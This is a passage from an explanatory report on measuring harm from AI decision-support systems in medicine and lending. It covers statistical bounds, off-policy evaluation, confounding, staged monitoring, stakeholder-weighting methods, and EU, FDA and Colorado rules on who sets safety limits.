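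Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much any data set can reveal about the harmed share. Take an outcome that is either good or bad, and write p₀ for the share of people who do well under the old option and p₁ for the share who do well under the new one. Then

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{harmed share} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

The upper limit holds because a person is harmed only if they would do well under the old option and badly under the new one. The lower limit holds because a fall in the success rate means that at least an equal share of people were harmed. Without further information, no statistical method can narrow this range.

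Richens and colleagues compare two treatments that both raise survival from 50% to 80%. One harms no patients and the other harms 10%, but trials of the two would give identical results, showing only that each treatment harms between 0% and 20% of patients.

Recording more about each patient narrows the range, because the analyst can apply the formula separately to each type of patient, such as a younger half and an older half, and then average the results.

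| Patients | Do well unaided | Do well with the system | Possible harmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Older half | 10% | 60% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone, ignoring age | 50% | 70% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone, using age | 50% | 70% | 5% to 15% |

The system raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, yet the trial proves that it harms at least 5% of patients. Kallus also shows that for the range to shrink to a single figure, the result under at least one of the two options must be certain for almost every type of patient whose treatment changes. Such certainty is rare in medicine. Researchers can also get a single figure by assumption, as with the monotonicity assumption for prediction sets.

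Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling looked slightly beneficial on average. The data were consistent with no harm until he used the information recorded about each person, which raised the lower limit on the share of people harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch must therefore leave some people without work they would otherwise have found, though he could not identify them from the bounds.

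For good-or-bad outcomes, the lower limit comes entirely from types of people who do worse *on average* after the change, like the younger patients in the table. Data can therefore prove only the kind of harm that Sarvet and Stensrud accept, a worse average among people with the same characteristics. Where the true figure falls between the lower and upper limits depends on counterfactuals that no trial observes. The result can be read as making the dispute over counterfactual harm less important in practice, because a hospital that counts only provable harm will end up comparing averages for recognisable groups.

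### Assuming a correlation and varying it

Li and colleagues deal with the missing information by assuming how a patient's two possible outcomes are related. They model both outcomes with bell curves and choose a correlation ρ between them. At ρ = 1, the patients who would do best under one action would also do best under the other. At ρ = 0, a patient's outcome under one action reveals nothing about her outcome under the other, beyond what the hospital already knows about her condition. For patients in the same state, the probability of harm is

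$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

where r and σ are the average and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are the same figures for the reference action, and Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A trial can measure everything in the formula except ρ.

Suppose the chosen action is better by one point on average, and outcomes under both actions have a standard deviation of two points.

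| Assumed ρ | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

Li and colleagues recommend treating ρ as a *sensitivity parameter* by repeating the analysis over a plausible range of values and checking whether the conclusion changes. In their HIV experiment they tried 0, 0.5 and 1, but negative values can also be realistic, for instance when a drug helps frail patients but its side effects hurt patients who would have done well without it.

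Varying ρ also doesn't cover every possibility, because the bell-curve model is an assumption. In the same example, Kallus's general bound for numerical outcomes allows the harmed share to be as high as 80%. In that case, most patients would lose a little and a few would gain a lot. A hospital may find that implausible, but would be relying on medical judgement to rule it out.

### Judging a policy from old records

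Trials are slow and can hurt people, so researchers often try to judge a new treatment policy from records of what doctors did in the past. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The most common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain it for sepsis. Each patient's weight is

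$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where π_e is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment a_t in state s_t, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would. If doctors give a drug to 20% of similar patients and the new policy gives it to all of them, each patient who got the drug counts five times and the others don't count.

This method works well for one decision. Over a series of decisions, the ratios multiply, and if the new policy always picks a single treatment at each step, any patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets zero weight. The next table shows how many of 10,000 records match the new policy at every decision.

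| Decisions per patient | Doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time | Doctors agree 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 3,277 | 313 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 10 |
| 20 | 115 | Fewer than 1 |

Researchers usually divide sepsis records into four-hour steps, so a single record can contain 20 decisions. If all 115 matching patients survived, the true death rate could still be as high as 2.6% by the rule of three.

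When weights vary, researchers report the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four patients with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of about 1.6, because one patient has most of the weight. More elaborate methods combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that these also depend on the effective sample size.

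Gottesman and colleagues tested four methods of estimating how well a treatment policy performs, using data from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Two methods gave estimates whose spread was many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100. The researchers used the other two to compare a learned policy, the doctors' own policy, random treatment and no treatment. The typical estimates for these policies were close together, and the uncertainty was large. The learned policy looked better than the doctors' policy under one method but not under the other.

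Replacing the weights with a predictive model gave steadier estimates, but they were far too optimistic. The team's reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount for delay, so a policy that saved everyone would score about 50. The model predicted a score of 70 for the learned policy, which would mean that nobody died and patients also left intensive care in less than half the usual time.

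### Hidden confounding

The effective sample grows as hospitals collect more records, but a *confounder*, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, can mislead researchers however many records they have. For example, if doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases, patients who receive it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug lowers the risk of death for severe and mild cases alike.

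| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

An analyst who doesn't know how ill each patient was will conclude that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death. If the records include severity, she can compare patients who were equally ill. If doctors judged severity from how the patient looked and didn't write it down, adding more records won't correct the error.

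Gottesman and colleagues saw a related failure in sepsis, where their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive care, and many had died, so the algorithm chose an option that the records hardly covered. In another test, where the algorithm could only decide when to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube too often because no other treatment was available to it. The learned policy also depended on how they summarised patients. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, and when they repeated the process with different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

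No statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues tell researchers to ask clinicians what is missing. In decision support, the records usually omit something, because the human is there partly to contribute knowledge the system lacks. If that knowledge improves a doctor's choices, it is also a hidden confounder in her records. Old records are therefore likely to be least trustworthy in the fields where people can add most to an AI system.

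Methods for this problem exist, but the evidence for them comes mostly from simulations. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested one in a sepsis simulator that hid the diabetes status of a quarter of patients. Researchers can check the method's estimate against the true answer in a simulator, which they can't do in a hospital.

### Where the methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on sepsis still uses importance weighting, with adjustments to keep the weights usable. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Shorter steps can capture rapid changes in a patient but require multiplying more ratios. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps.

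Their first adjustment evaluates a softened policy, which follows the learned policy 90% of the time and imitates the doctors the other 10%. A mismatch then cuts a patient's weight to a tenth instead of to zero. In the 20-decision example with 80% agreement, this would raise the effective sample from about 115 to about 250. The second adjustment caps very large weights. Both make the estimates steadier, but the first evaluates a slightly different policy from the learned one, and the second adds some bias.

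Sun and Tang found that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall in one of their two training set-ups, but the pattern changed in the other. They also had to estimate the doctors' habits. They made two estimates but reported results with only one, because the other gave a low effective sample size. Their method assumes that a computed summary of each patient's history contains everything relevant.

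In their 2026 work on individual harm, Li and colleagues evaluate their policies by importance weighting and similarly assume that the records contain every confounder. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the records, and they leave limits on harm under hidden confounding to future research.

### What survives weak data

The proposals for extending average reward differ a good deal in how much they ask of the data.

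| Proposal | With a few hundred trial cases | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Works for common harms | The effect of a rare harm on the average |
| Ban on a specified action | Needs no outcome data to enforce | Whether the ban itself does harm |
| Limit on a failure rate | Works for limits of a few per cent | Limits near 1 in 1,000 |
| CVaR | Works for the worst tenth | The worst thousandth |
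| No-harm rule | Gives a range, sometimes a wide one | The exact share harmed, without further assumptions |
| Fairness between groups | Works for a few large groups | Small groups and rare failures within them |

A penalty for deaths can give false reassurance, because it produces a score even when there is too little data to measure the risk. If each death subtracts 50 points and one occurs in every 1,000 cases, the average falls by 0.05 points, which is well within the error of a 400-case trial. The hospital would probably see no deaths in the trial and so apply no penalty. A Seldonian algorithm makes the lack of evidence clear, since it returns no policy when there is too little data.

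### Starting small and watching

The same arithmetic applies to drug regulators, who continue to collect data after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that planned to include 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few patients to have liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and a second one from a different period.

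A hospital could introduce action sets in the same way, with 300 patients first and 3,000 only if the first stage goes well. If the system has a fault that kills 1% of patients, about three will die in the first stage, and there is a 95% chance that at least one death will reveal the fault. If the hospital started with 3,000 patients, about 30 would die. But small stages don't make rare faults easier to find. A fault that kills 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 72% chance of causing no deaths in either stage, so monitoring has to continue as long as the system is in use.

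Monitoring also detects changes in the patients, the doctors or the AI model, any of which can make an earlier record of safe performance irrelevant. It works best if the hospital keeps assigning some cases at random to unaided doctors. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether a rise in deaths was caused by the system or by something else, such as a bad winter.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

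The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial in which professionals make real decisions at several values of ε, with records of deaths, group membership and the severity of each case before treatment. Randomisation removes confounding, and the recorded characteristics narrow the bounds on harm. If the value of ε with the highest average reward also had the fewest deaths and the best results for every group, the choice between the proposals would hardly matter for that system. If different values did best on different measures, as in the invented hospital, the trial would show how much each kind of protection lowers average reward.

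Such a trial could also ask doctors to write down their intended treatment before they see the action set. Only patients whose treatment then changes can be better or worse off because of the set. If the set changes the treatment of 4% of patients, it can harm at most 4%, even if nobody knows how those patients would otherwise have fared. Over a series of decisions, the figure would be higher, because the hospital would have to count every patient whose treatment changed at any point. Writing down the plan might make doctors think harder than usual, which the trial could check by asking only half of them to do it.

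For chronic conditions, researchers can sometimes observe both options in the same person. A patient with diabetes could alternate months with and without a dosing system, and comparing her blood sugar would show fairly directly which suits her better. This comparison isn't possible for a treatment that might kill her, so the hospital would have to base its decision on a range of estimates.

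## Who sets the limits and what the law requires

Even if a hospital had run the ideal trial and knew exactly how every patient fared at every value of ε, it couldn't choose a setting until someone had decided how much a death counts, or how many deaths are too many. Every proposal for extending average reward leaves a decision of this kind open.

| Proposal | What someone has to choose | Choices that lead to medium sets in the invented hospital |
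|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Points deducted per death | Anything above 1 |
| Fixed limit | The outcome to limit, and the ceiling | Any ceiling on deaths below 10% |
| CVaR | The worst fraction to average | Any fraction below 90% |
| No-harm rule | The baseline, and the penalty per harmed patient | Unaided doctors, and a penalty between 1 and 9 points |
| Limit on the group gap | The groups, the measure, and the largest gap | Groups A and B, average scores, and a gap of at least 1.125 but under 5 |

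A filter for unsafe actions also needs a list of what to ban, and a Seldonian test needs a tolerated error rate. The ranges in the table are wide enough that people who disagree about the exact number could still agree on the setting, but the ranges may be narrower in real systems.

### Why accuracy data cannot choose

Two board members can accept every figure from the trial and still disagree about whether an extra point for 70 patients is worth ten lives. More data would make the figures more precise but would not settle that disagreement. Picking the option with the highest average also involves a value judgement, because it weighs deaths against points without stating how much each counts.

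Someone also has to choose which groups to compare, because the data can't determine this. If half the patients in every block are women, the gap between women and men is zero at every setting, even though half of group B dies under narrow sets. Checking every group isn't practical. US health law names six protected traits, and splitting each into two categories gives 64 combinations. A trial of 3,000 patients would average about 47 per combination, and 47 cases without a death rule out only death rates above about 6%.

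### Four possible choosers

Developers often set the limits by default, because they write the score. They know the system best, but they gain when hospitals adopt it. Their choices can also depend on what data they happen to have, as with the five-year horizon in the UK liver scheme.

Doctors know their patients and are responsible for the results. But if each doctor chose how heavily the system penalises a patient's death, a patient's risk would depend on which doctor was on duty.

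A regulator can impose one limit on every hospital. In principle the public can hold the regulator to account, but in practice it may not consult anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026 without seeking public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of that size.

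The people affected have the strongest claim to set the limits, because their lives are at stake, but their choice depends on whether they know their blocks when asked. If the invented hospital's patients knew their blocks and voted between narrow and medium sets, narrow sets would win by 70 votes to 10, with 20 patients indifferent. If they voted before knowing their blocks, many would refuse a 10% risk of death. Patients with a well-organised charity are also more likely to be heard.

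It would be sensible for the developer to publish how each setting affects each group, and for a body that includes patients to choose among the settings.

### A method for combining several interests

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a procedure for giving several parties a say in a system's recommendations.

1. The designers list the stakeholders, the possible actions and the possible outcomes.
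2. They train a model on past cases to predict the outcome of each action.
3. Each stakeholder gives every combination of situation, action and outcome a reward from 0 to 1. If there are too many combinations, a second model learns from a sample and fills in the rest.
4. The system calculates each stakeholder's expected reward from each action.
5. The designers try out several rules for turning these rewards into one decision, and measure how each rule performs on past cases.
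6. They choose the rule with the best overall score and use it for new cases.

The choice of rule in step 5 can change the decision. In this invented example, a loan applicant has a 40% chance of repaying a full loan. The bank scores full repayment as 1 and anything less as 0, so a full loan has an expected score of 0.4. The other figures are calculated similarly.

| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Lowest reward | Product |
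|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The bank alone would refuse. Maximin leads to the smaller loan and the Nash product to the full one.

To pick between rules, the method scores each rule D on measures such as accuracy, profit and equality between groups:

$$S(D) = \sum_{h} w_h\, \tilde P(D, M_h).$$

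P̃ is the rule's result on measure M_h, rescaled so that the worst rule tried gets 0 and the best gets 1. The user of the framework sets the weights w.

Vineis and colleagues tested this on data from the online lender Lending Club, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders. Rules that served a single aim tended to be the most accurate, but they did worse on demographic parity and recommended a narrower range of actions than the compromise rules. A better prediction model or more training data raised accuracy and profit but did not improve the other measures as much. When the researchers made the stakeholders more self-interested, performance and fairness conflicted more.

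A second test used a randomised experiment on whether home visits improve infants' cognitive test scores. Maximising the total score meant recommending visits for every family. The framework also accounted for a healthcare provider's costs, a policy maker's concern for equality and a parent's wish for the child to do well.

The researchers wrote the rewards for both tests themselves, based on what a typical stakeholder might want, and added random noise. No borrowers or parents took part. The tests therefore show that the method can combine the preferences it is given, but not that the results would satisfy real borrowers or parents.

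The method also assumes that stakeholders are honest. In the invented example, an applicant could change the maximin decision from the smaller loan to the full one by claiming that the smaller loan was worth only 0.3 to him. Vineis and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Another weakness is that whoever sets the weights and chooses which rules to compare can determine which rule wins. In the invented hospital, the same scoring formula might give a weight of 0.6 to the mean score and 0.4 to avoiding deaths. If the hospital compares all four options, medium sets score 0.96 and narrow sets 0.60. If it first drops unaided doctors and wide sets, which nobody was going to choose, medium sets fall to 0.40 and narrow sets win. This happens because rescaling now treats the 0.1-point difference in means as the whole range from worst to best.

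Critics of participatory design raise broader objections, several of which Vineis and colleagues cite. Some warn of "participation washing", where a company consults people mainly for show. Feffer and colleagues object that many projects ask for people's preferences once and never build them into how the system runs. Maas and Inglés argue that the people affected also need power over monitoring and auditing. Vineis and colleagues reply that participation is rare partly because it is hard to scale, and that a reusable method would help. This is plausible, but a reusable method would also make it easier to skip the consultation and invent the rewards.

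### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of them matter most for decision support.

Article 9, on *risk management*, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. This has the form of a safety limit, but the article does not specify the number. Technical standards could help to set it, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the duties.

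Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. It doesn't specify which groups should have equal results, or how equal those results should be. To measure a gap between ethnic groups, a provider needs to know patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, lets providers use such data when no alternative would work, if they secure the data and delete them afterwards. Hospitals and others that use a system may do the same but don't have to.

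Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. The override requirement fits badly with compulsory action sets, whose guarantees depend on the doctor being unable to restore a missing option. A hospital could perhaps comply by letting a senior colleague override the system, but each override would weaken the guarantee.

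None of these three duties applied in December 2026. The Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

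### US rules for medical tools

A US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the FDA's reading of the four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information of the kind doctors normally discuss, such as symptoms and published guidelines.
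- It supports a professional's judgement and doesn't replace it.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation herself.

Under the third condition, software may offer a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but not a single directive. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

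Time pressure matters under the fourth condition because people rely more on software when they have no time to think. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours is not. A sepsis alarm also counts as a device.

On this reading, an action set that a doctor may ignore could qualify for the exemption, but a compulsory one probably couldn't, because it overrides her judgement and, at ε = 0, amounts to a single directive. The developer could still sell a compulsory set under FDA oversight. The guidance is not binding (Katten, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*).

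A separate federal rule bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), hospitals and other covered bodies must make "reasonable efforts" to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, using cost as a stand-in for need disadvantaged Black patients. A tool that predicted need from past costs alone would seem to fall outside these two duties, although the general ban would still apply.

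In October 2025, a court struck down gender identity provisions in the wider rule. A Federal Register notice confirmed in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force, so the duties on decision tools appear to stand. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that changing priorities and a reorganisation at the health department had made the department's intentions unclear.

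### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty, along with compulsory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

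Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in fields such as jobs, lending and education. Constraining a decision counts as influencing it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), so action sets would presumably be covered. But the law generally exempts healthcare bodies covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, so it matters more for banks than for hospitals.

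From 1 January 2027, a bank that uses such a system must tell applicants about it. If the bank turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the bank must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, and must not simply defer to the system.

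Colorado adopted detailed regulations under its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act in November 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) had objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the law and that the state had published no estimate of the cost to businesses. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an order blocking the law, and that the state can't enforce it until 14 days after the court decides that request.

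The table compares these rules with the proposals for extending average reward.

| Rule | What it most resembles | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, risk management | A safety limit that the provider sets | No |
| AI Act, bias | A duty to look for group gaps and correct them | No |
| AI Act, human oversight | A duty of process | No |
| FDA guidance | A test of which software to regulate | No |
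| Federal rule on patient care tools | A ban on discrimination, with duties of process | No |
| Colorado's law | A duty of process | Only deadlines, such as 30 days |

A developer could therefore comply with every rule in the table and still have to decide how many deaths to accept.

### Procedure or formula

Colorado's law is close to the more general view that the right to an explanation, a challenge and an appeal matters more than any formula. People will keep disagreeing about how much weight to give a death, but they may accept a decision they dislike if they can see the reasons and someone with authority listens to their objection. Appeals can also reveal harms that nobody thought to define. In the UK liver scheme, for example, patients drew attention to what the score left out about life on the waiting list.

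Supporters of fixed limits reply that the worst-affected people often can't appeal. The B2 patients who die with narrow sets can't appeal, and a survivor would probably never learn which treatment the system had removed. Appeals also correct only one case at a time. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 creditworthy applicants, 20 of them ask for a review, and the reviewer reverses half of those decisions. Ten people get loans, but the other 90 don't, and the bank keeps the same rule.

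A reviewer also needs a standard to judge by. In Colorado, an applicant can correct wrong data but not a prediction or a score. If the data are right but the score is unfairly low, the result of the review depends on what the reviewer thinks a fair score would be. A published limit on the gap between groups would at least give the applicant a standard to cite.

The balance between fair procedures and limits set in advance depends on what is at stake. Someone wrongly refused a loan can appeal and still get the money, so a good procedure can repair much of the damage. But when a mistake can kill a patient, a hospital needs a limit in place before it treats anyone.
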